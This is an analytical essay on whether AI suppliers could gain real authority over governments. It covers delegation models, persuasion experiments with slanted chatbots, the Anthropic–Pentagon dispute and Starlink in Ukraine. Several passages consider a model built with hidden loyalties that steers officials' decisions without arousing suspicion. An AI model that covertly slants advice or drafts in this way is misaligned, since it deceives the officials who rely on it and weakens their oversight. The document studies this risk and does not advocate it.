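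Denmark's digital ministry decided to replace its Microsoft office software with open-source programs. The minister, Caroline Stage, said too much of the country's public digital infrastructure depended on a few foreign suppliers. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) suggest in *Infrastructural Capture* that other European governments could follow. The Danish case shows that a government can act early on such a worry, but office software is much easier to replace than an AI model that staff have connected to all their files.

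### Where influence could enter

A minister who asks an AI model for a summary of twenty studies reads only the findings that the model includes. Every sentence in the summary can be true even if the most inconvenient study is missing. Suppliers of information had this kind of power long before AI. Späth and Molinero Junior note that oil companies, as the main sources of technical and geopolitical information about oil, often framed the questions that governments were trying to regulate. Officials at least knew that an oil company had a stake in the answer, whereas someone reading an AI summary may not think of it as anybody's advice.

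Drafting gives a supplier another way to influence government, because a sentence in a first draft tends to survive unless somebody has a reason to change it. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said at an event that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result the best it had written in five years. Congress uses such reports to supervise the military, so the model's wording can reach officials in both the Pentagon and Congress. An editor will probably catch a false number but may not notice that the draft omits a paragraph on cost overruns.

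Software that sorts cases can produce non-decisions in bulk. If a fraud unit can examine only 500 of 10,000 suspicious claims, the software's ranking determines which 9,500 go unexamined. American tax and health agencies have tested AI for sorting cases, detecting fraud and deciding on benefits. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI will help manage its classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department wants to fix slow, outdated procedures. But classification also determines what reporters, courts and most members of Congress can find out, so a slight bias toward secrecy would be hard for outsiders to detect.

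Speed makes checking even harder. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system for choosing military targets. A commander can refuse every option the system lists, but she is much less likely to think of one it left out.

A supplier can also change a model after an agency has approved it. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) points out that AI companies revise their systems' rules unilaterally, and that users can't take their accumulated history to a competitor. Even a model that runs on the user's own computer may follow permissions that the supplier can rewrite. Stanger is mostly concerned with ordinary users, though, and a government can negotiate better terms.

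The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI suggests such negotiation has limits. It allows "any lawful use" of the models, but OpenAI runs them in its own cloud and keeps control of their safety systems. Tillipman (2026) argues that this control could restrict the military more in practice than the written limits Anthropic sought in its dispute with the Pentagon. She thinks the government's failure to secure enough transparency and audit rights matters more than the wording about permitted uses.

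The last channel is the loss of expertise, which can happen even if the model has no slant. Analysts who let software do their research get less practice, and an agency that needs fewer analysts stops hiring them. South Africa's tax authority kept its legal powers but lost many of the people who knew how to use them. An agency that relies on AI could gradually end up in the same position as its analysts retire, and everyone involved might welcome the savings.

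### How much authority moves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the official is informed with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*, the adviser decides with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an official is well informed in 60 percent of her cases and her human adviser in 50 percent. If the adviser decides the cases where only the adviser is well informed, that is 20 percent of the total (0.4 × 0.5). Now suppose an AI system can make an informed proposal in 95 percent of cases, and the official has come to rely on it and is well informed in only 20 percent. The system's proposals then determine the outcome in 76 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.95).

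If just one of the two numbers changed, the share would rise only about a third as much. It would be 38 percent with the better adviser and an official who still did her own research, and 40 percent with the old adviser and an official who had stopped doing it. An agency that buys excellent AI and also keeps its own experts therefore gives up much less authority than one that lets them go.

The official might be happy with 76 percent, because she works less and the cases in which nobody knows enough to choose fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. Her influence shrinks, but she is worse off only if the system's aims differ from hers.

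In the model, her best option is worth 1, and *α* is the share of that value she gets from the adviser's favorite option. Before subtracting the effort of doing her own research, she can expect 0.6 + 0.2*α* under the old arrangement and 0.2 + 0.76*α* under the new one, so the new arrangement is worse for her when *α* is below about 0.71. If the AI system's proposals serve her 90 percent as well as her own best choice, her expected value rises from 0.78 to 0.88. If they serve her only half as well, it falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

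These numbers are invented, but the reasoning helps show where a supplier's influence would do damage. An AI company has no obvious interest in which bridge a transport department repairs first, so an official who follows its model on bridges probably loses little. It does have a stake in data-center permits, AI regulation and the next software contract. Slanted advice on those subjects alone would look like regulatory capture, or state capture if it affected several institutions. Full rule would also require the firm to have preferences about the many other questions a government decides.

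### Experiments on slanted models

Experiments have shown that slanted AI can change what people write, think and choose. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their plans with a chatbot, which in some cases had a liberal or conservative slant, and could then change them. Participants who had a slanted chatbot moved their budgets toward its slant, even when it went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less.

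*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, tested what makes a model persuasive. Nineteen models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more so. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate. An agency can write its own instructions, but the supplier usually controls the training, which had the larger effect.

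The best evidence on default wording comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that suggested text favoring one side were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterward.

None of these experiments tested officials. A mayor has a finance department, a council and voters who will notice if the veterans' center closes, while participants in an online study have little reason to resist. But the participants talked to the model for only a few minutes, and an official might use the same one every day for years. The studies are good evidence that a slanted model would have some effect in a government office, but they can't show how large it would be.

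### The loop between outsourcing and dependence

Späth and Molinero Junior think a government's reliance on technology companies reinforces itself. The government hands a complicated task to a company that does it better, then comes to depend on that company. This dependence gives the company political leverage, which it uses to win more government work. They call this the privatization-dependency loop and argue that it could slowly turn into state capture. They don't treat outsourcing as capture in itself, because a state can pay a company to do a job while still deciding what the job is.

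Their best evidence comes from cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and storage from companies such as Amazon. In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract with Amazon to serve all the US intelligence agencies. Federal spending on cloud services was about $17 billion in 2024 and could reach $30 billion or more by 2028. Suppliers have offered the government discounts of up to 75 percent. Leaving a supplier is harder than joining one because agencies have to move their data and rebuild systems that fit that company's technology. Government auditors found that restrictive licenses had raised costs or reduced choices at six agencies, some of which had to buy the same software again to use it in the cloud.

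AI could make an agency more dependent on its supplier. If the agency switches models, its staff have to learn the new one, recheck its results and rebuild the procedures around it. Späth and Molinero Junior add that an agency may adopt the categories a model uses to sort people and problems, and then find it hard to imagine others. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

There is good evidence for the first half of the loop, that outsourcing creates dependence, but much weaker evidence for the second. SpaceX's revenue from Pentagon contracts rose from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, while Elon Musk gained political power. But SpaceX had also cut the cost of reaching orbit to about one-eleventh of the Space Shuttle's, which is reason enough to hire it. Testing the loop would require finding a company that won contracts because the government already depended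 on it, even though its price and quality didn't justify them.

The CIA's later cloud contract also counts against a loop that tightens around a single firm. In 2020 the agency replaced its Amazon contract with one shared by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Späth and Molinero Junior reply that using several suppliers spreads the risk but leaves the government just as dependent on private companies. They are right about the industry as a whole, but four competitors ready to take over its work would be a serious problem for a firm that wanted to rule. Späth and Molinero Junior also say that the companies' shared incentives explain their growing influence better than any "coherent conspiracy" does. Wall Street had a similar kind of influence before 2008, and no single bank could use it to give orders.

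Politicians can still make the big decisions when a government depends on a company's systems. In April 2025 the immigration agency ICE signed a $30 million contract with Palantir for ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines databases to speed up deportations. Donald Trump had already promised mass deportations. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that deportations on that scale would be far slower and more expensive without such systems. Palantir gained influence over how the government carried out the policy, but there is no sign that it chose the policy.

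### Rival models and the power to overrule

No public evidence shows that a supplier has deliberately slanted the AI it sells to a government in order to steer policy. The closest thing is Tom Davidson's complaint that changes to Grok made it promote Musk's politics. His complaint was about the public chatbot, and Grok's arrival on the Pentagon's portal doesn't show that the military's version has the same problem.

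Deliberate steering would also be hard to do well. Unlike a human adviser with an agenda, an AI company often won't know which decision an official is using its model to make, especially on a classified network. The company would have to build in a preference beforehand, and the model would have to recognize when to act on it without arousing suspicion. A crude preference, such as praising the company in every answer, would be easy to build but also easy to notice. A subtle one would require something like the hidden loyalties in Alex Kastner's story.

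Officials can guard against slanted answers by putting the same question to several models. If Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok agree about a weapons program, a slant from Google is unlikely to be the reason. This works less well when all the companies want the same answer, such as on whether the government should limit the growth of AI capabilities. It also takes longer, and officials often turn to AI because they are short of time.

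Officials can also reject a model's drafts, reorder its lists or ignore its warnings, and no Granville doctrine obliges them to resign if they do. How much this protects them depends on *E*, the chance that they know enough to see what is wrong with its output.

The government could also demand better terms. GSA has drafted a contract clause on testing, transparency and the right to leave a supplier. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees that there are real gaps in these areas but criticizes the draft for adding politically driven conditions, including some on how the AI performs. An official's briefing could therefore be slanted by her own government as well as by a company.

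*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centers of power, alongside people, states and businesses. It points out that agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on delegating authority, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court assume that a human official did the work. Whether a company controls such a system is a separate question. If a model has a bias that nobody intended and its maker can't direct, the official who relies on it loses real authority, but the company may not gain any.

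### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about a more open transfer of power. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

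Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

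All three executives say that people should keep formal authority. Their statements are weak evidence about real authority, which can shift without anyone proposing it. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger has chosen the destination. It is less clear in a ministry, where drafting a budget memo is a task, but if the minister signs every memo unread, the drafter is making the budget. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions.

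Anthropic says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. If the training works, it should make Claude less likely to resist an official who wants to overrule it, but it can't ensure that the official reads the memos Claude drafts. Anthropic has some experience of this problem, since by September 2026 Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code. Its engineers can reject any line, but they would lose much of the time they save if they checked every line as carefully as if they had written it themselves.

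## Disputes between the US government and suppliers it depends on

A government learns how much it depends on a supplier when they have a dispute. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026 and lost its Pentagon business. In 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX limited the satellite service that Ukraine's army relied on, and in 2025 Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carried American astronauts.

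### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the military asked Claude to do.

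The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on its GenAI.mil portal, it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

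In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the phrase "any lawful use". A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two limits left a large gray area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a company over individual cases. The official also admitted that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement".

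Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to the military, declaring it a supply-chain risk and stopping the government and its partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

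Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the memo justifying it. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

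### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

The law at issue in San Francisco covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing them. She also struck down the government-wide ban, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

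The law at issue in Washington dates from 2018 and is broader. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

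According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

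On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands but the government-wide ban does not, so civilian agencies can use Claude again.

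### Veto or punishment?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set limits on surveillance and weapons. If a supplier forbids something that the law allows, its judgment replaces the government's, though voters didn't elect executives like Amodei and can't remove them. The limits that Anthropic chose may be popular, but another company could use a similar contract clause to stop the military from defending an ally that its owner disliked.

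Officials also feared that the company might interfere during a crisis. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

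Anthropic can also be seen as a seller that stated its terms and offered to help an unhappy customer leave. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. He could have let the contract lapse, but he used a power that Congress created against saboteurs and tried to cut the company off from private customers too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. Trade groups told the court that their members feared the same treatment. If the government can label a company a national security risk for refusing a contract term, the company has little real freedom to refuse. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

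The argument about a veto depends on whether the Pentagon had other suppliers. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). While the Pentagon relied on one model, a company that refused to supply AI for a purpose could come close to deciding whether the military pursued it. Once the Pentagon had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, Anthropic's terms restricted only the use of Anthropic's product.

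The government's concern was therefore reasonable in February 2026, but it doesn't justify the order to contractors. The government's own lawyers backed away from that order, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### Seven months to replace Claude

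Anthropic had less leverage over the Pentagon than talk of a veto suggested. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The company could only refuse to provide the next version, which would have hurt the Pentagon gradually as its version of Claude fell behind competing models.

The government had powerful tools against Anthropic besides the designation. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic complied immediately, saying the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about two and a half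 weeks later.

The US military could not replace Claude as quickly as Hegseth banned it. When he announced the ban, Claude was helping the military choose and rank targets in Iran through Palantir's Maven system. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that, according to sources who spoke to The Washington Post, the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. According to Scientific American, staff have to remove such a tool from each system separately, and any successor must pass security reviews before it can handle classified work.

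The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, which ran out in early September. On September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, Maven had switched months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reason to make the change sound easy, since Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. Even so, the Pentagon needed only about seven months to replace a supplier it had relied on in a war.

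Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors. But the government was still interested in the company. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy it.

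### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX had a stronger position in Ukraine. Its Starlink satellites began providing internet service there within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian soldiers soon used it to fly drones and direct artillery. No other company could offer a similar service. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX could immediately turn its service on or off in specific areas from California.

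That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection near the coast. Coverage there was already off, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off, but later corrected this. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions on Crimea meant he needed government approval to turn on coverage there, and that he would have done so if President Biden had ordered it.

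The sanctions are a fair defense of that refusal, but not of the order Reuters reported in July 2025. People familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Troops lost contact with one another, surveillance drones failed, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled, according to a Ukrainian military official. Ukraine recaptured the town later that fall. One source linked the order to Musk's fear that Ukrainian gains would provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

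If Reuters is right, a businessman overruled an army during an offensive in its own country. His fear of nuclear war was not foolish, and officials in Washington shared it. But governments were responsible for weighing that risk, and neither Ukraine nor the United States had authorized him to do it for them.

Ukraine could do almost nothing in return. It had no power over an American company, and punishing SpaceX would have left Ukrainian soldiers without communications. A replacement was years away, since the European Union's planned satellite network was not due to offer full service until about 2030. So Ukraine gave way and kept using Starlink.

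Washington had more influence, and it used money to regain some of the real authority SpaceX had exercised over part of the battlefield. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink service in Ukraine, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the following year. Musk dropped the request in October, after CNN revealed it, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a Starlink contract for Ukraine. SpaceX also created Starshield, a separate service for governments. Isaacson writes that this let the US government decide how the military could use the satellites.

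### Musk, Trump and the Dragon spacecraft

On June 5, 2025, a week after leaving his government post, Musk was attacking Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump suggested that the government could save billions of dollars by canceling Musk's contracts and subsidies. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately".

Dragon was then the only American spacecraft that regularly carried crews to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned without its astronauts. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to buy seats from Russia until Starliner was ready, which would probably have taken a year or more.

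Musk took back the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised him to calm down. Carrying it out would have hurt him badly too, because SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts and needed federal licenses to launch its rockets. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged the president to seize the company under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later raised with Amodei.

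The president's threat was not much stronger. Reuters reported that the White House had asked the Pentagon and NASA for details of their SpaceX contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. Both men had backed down. Being almost irreplaceable had protected Musk's contracts, but it did not win him the political argument over the bill, which Trump signed on July 4.

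### How far dependence works as a lever

The supplier's power depended more on how long the government would need to replace it than on how good its product was. Hegseth could drop Claude even though he admired it, because competitors could do the job within months. Trump kept SpaceX despite his fury at Musk because nobody else could launch the government's satellites and astronauts soon enough. An AI firm's advantage could last much longer if it pulled far ahead of its competitors, or if agencies built so much around its models that replacing them would take several years instead of seven months.

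Threats also encourage customers to look for other suppliers. After Musk's outburst, The Washington Post reported that officials at NASA and the Pentagon had urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft. Michael now wants the military to have several AI models at all times. A supplier that uses its leverage once may have less the next time, although building new rockets takes far longer than signing new AI contracts.

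Ukraine was the only case where a supplier's power changed what a government could do in a war. Musk could act alone and immediately, no contract stopped him, and the country he harmed could not punish him. In the disputes with Washington, the government could ban the companies' products, withhold licenses or even try to take the companies over. Anthropic's best defense was to sue, so it relied on judges whose authority came from the same state.

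A company that ruled through the Pentagon would not have received Hegseth's ultimatum or ended up in a lawsuit, because its allies there would have dropped the demand before it reached Amodei. Anthropic's public fight is good evidence that it did not control the officials it was dealing with. But public fights are a skewed sample of dealings between suppliers and governments, because they leave out every case in which one side gave in beforehand. Musk's reported order over Kherson came closer to quiet rule than either of the Washington disputes, and the public did not hear about it for nearly three years.

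## Whether a government left in place can still check the firm

Most of the private powers in these cases eventually lost some or all of their hold over government, though few lost it quickly.

| Case | Main lever | Who commanded force | Could the government replace the service? | Was control reversed, and by what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in India, Egypt and Nigeria | Advice that local rulers could not refuse | Britain | Control did not rest on a service | Only when Britain gave up power |
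| Southern Pacific in California | Favors, party nominations and control of transport | State and federal governments | Not in most towns | Yes, after about thirty years, by voters and new laws |
| Wall Street before 2008 | Shared beliefs, careers and fear of a collapse | Federal government | A single bank, but not the whole industry | Partly, by the crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act |
| The Guptas in South Africa | President Zuma and his appointees | The South African state | Easily | Yes, by the press, the courts and Zuma's own party |
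| U.S. Steel in Gary | Fear of losing jobs | City, state and federal governments | Not as an employer | Partly, by a local law and federal prosecutors |
| AI firms and Congress | Lobbying and election money | Federal government | Mostly, from rival firms | The firms never controlled the agenda |
| AI systems in government offices | Advice, drafts and rankings | The governments that use them | Mostly, while rivals exist | Nobody has shown any control to reverse |
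| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Limits in a contract | Federal government | In about seven months | Yes, by a switch to competitors |
| SpaceX in Ukraine | Power to cut off service | Ukraine and Russia | Not for years | Partly, by American money and a Pentagon contract |

None of the companies had an army, and those that dealt with their own government could not stop it from overruling them on something important. SpaceX, which was dealing with a foreign government, gave up the least.

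The table may make formal governments look stronger than they are. No company in it reached full rule, so it can't show whether a government could remove one that had. It also leaves out any company whose control nobody discovered.

### An emperor without power

When many people want to end a company's control over a government, whoever moves first takes a large risk. A general who ignored a company-controlled cabinet on his own initiative would be a mutineer, but if a court had ruled the cabinet's order illegal, he would be obeying the law and could expect other officers to obey it too. Institutions that the company left in place can therefore bring its opponents together, even if those institutions have long had no real authority.

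Japan's emperors are an extreme example. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns governed the country, while the emperors had formal authority but almost no power. In 1858, under American pressure to sign a trade treaty, the shogunate asked the imperial court to approve it. Emperor Kōmei refused, and the shogunate signed anyway. Its enemies could then accuse it of disloyalty to the emperor and present themselves as his loyal subjects.

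In late 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, resigned in the hope of keeping some influence. On January 3, 1868, opponents led by the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū proclaimed the return of imperial rule under the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji. Later that month about 5,000 of their troops fought 15,000 of the shogunate's near Kyoto. They carried the emperor's banner, which marked the shogunate's troops as rebels. One of the shogunate's allies changed sides during the battle, and another shut its castle to the retreating troops. The smaller army won, partly because of the banner and partly because it had modern weapons and capable commanders. The war ended in June 1869.

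Alex Kastner's fictional executive ends up in a position like that of Japan's shoguns, who ruled while an emperor stayed on the throne. The shoguns' opponents restored imperial rule in 1868, which suggests that the executive would be less secure than he looks. But the Tokugawa shoguns had lasted more than 260 years by then, and even after 1868, men from Satsuma and Chōshū mostly governed in the young emperor's name.

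The khedive Abbas also had formal authority when he dismissed his ministers in 1893, yet he backed down within three days. Britain had a garrison in Cairo, whereas the Japanese emperor's supporters had their own armies. Formal authority helps a company's opponents only if people with weapons obey it. In a modern democracy they usually do, because soldiers and police take orders from the government. A company that ruled through a president would depend on this obedience too, and could lose it as soon as a new president took office.

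A company that does not fully rule also has a reason to want independent courts, because they can protect it from a hostile president. The same independence lets judges rule against the company. Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits against the government in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and lost the other a month later (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

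### How an elite can cancel a reform

A government that wins back formal authority may still be unable to check the firm. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a mathematical model in which a country becomes a democracy but its economic rules still favor the rich. They separate legal power, which the constitution gives to different groups, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or good organization. When a reform gives citizens more legal power, the elite has a reason to build more informal power, and it may build enough to cancel out the reform's effect.

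The model has a small elite and a much larger group of citizens. They compete again in each period:

- Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on informal power, for example on bribes, lobbying or armed gangs.
- Chance determines how well the citizens organize. In a democracy, they also have a fixed advantage in legal power.
- The stronger side chooses the economic rules for that period and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next one.

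The elite spends money to win because it has few members and each of them gains a lot. Citizens could spend money too, but each would gain so little from winning that nobody does.

Suppose that the elite has *M* members who each spend *u*, and that each unit of spending buys *k* units of power. The elite wins if

*kMu* ≥ *w* + *h*.

Here *w* measures how well the citizens happen to organize, and *h* is their legal advantage in a democracy. In a dictatorship *h* is zero. Members of the elite keep spending until another unit would cost more than the improvement in their chances is worth. If money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, they stop at the same chance of winning in both, but each of them has to spend an extra *h*/(*kM*) to reach that chance in a democracy.

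For example, let *k* be 1, and let ten members of the elite each spend 5 in a dictatorship, for a total power of 50. Democracy then gives the citizens a legal advantage of 20. Each member of the elite responds by spending 7, for a total of 70. Subtracting the citizens' advantage leaves 50 again, so the economic rules are as likely to favor the elite as they were in the dictatorship.

Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that abolishing democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy, so the elite often has enough power to choose the policy but not enough to end elections. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. In this version, policy favors the elite more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because the elite also spends money trying to abolish democracy. Citizens still prefer democracy if they care enough about the public services it provides.

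The elite in this model keeps elections because it can't abolish them, while the AI firm in the thesis keeps them by choice, but the outcome for voters could be much the same. The model also predicts that a smaller elite will spend more per member and win more often. A single company would be the limiting case, since it wouldn't have to persuade anyone else to pay a share.

### When the cancellation fails

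The elite fully cancels the reform only under special conditions. It makes up only part of its loss if money buys less power in a democracy than in a dictatorship, or if each additional unit of influence costs more than the last. The prediction that policy favors the elite more often in a democracy also depends on a technical assumption about how chance affects the citizens' strength.

A large enough legal advantage for citizens can make the elite stop spending to fight democracy, which then becomes permanent. A moderate increase in that advantage can instead make the elite fight harder, because it has more to fear from democracy. Even when the advantage is large, both outcomes may remain possible, and which one occurs can depend on what people expect.

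Acemoglu and Robinson therefore recommend combining democratic reform with measures that make influence less effective or less profitable. They cite the American South after the Civil War as a failure. Freed slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept their plantations and cheap labor through intimidation, disenfranchisement and limits on workers' movement. Effective reform took almost a hundred more years. England's revolution of 1688 worked better because it both strengthened Parliament and abolished old privileges and trading monopolies.

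California used a similar combination against the Southern Pacific. The direct primary made the railroad's influence over party conventions much less useful, and a stronger commission left the company with less to gain from controlling politics. But power companies spent heavily against ballot initiatives in the 1920s, as the model predicts.

The model fits AI firms less well in two respects. It treats the elite as a single group with the same aims, but AI companies and their executives paid for both sides of the 2026 election campaign. In the model, an elite that loses also keeps its wealth and can try again in the next period, while a government that broke up or nationalized an AI company would prevent it from doing so.

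### If nobody's refusal matters

Citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model have some power because there are so many of them. They would lose much of it if AI took over the work that leaders now need other people to do. Forethought described this danger in its report on coups. Rose Hadshar, who worked on that report, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI would also let people turn money into power faster.

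A billionaire today has to find skilled people willing to do the job, and organizations become hard to manage beyond a certain size. An AI company could run as many copies of an AI worker as its computing power allowed. In the model, *k* would rise because each dollar would buy more influence, and *w* would fall because strikes and resignations would no longer hurt anyone.

Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote. In a scenario she described to Qureshi, small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering bigger handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence people's views on questions such as whether AI deserves rights. This is close to captured democracy, except that handouts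 rather than public services keep citizens loyal to the system.

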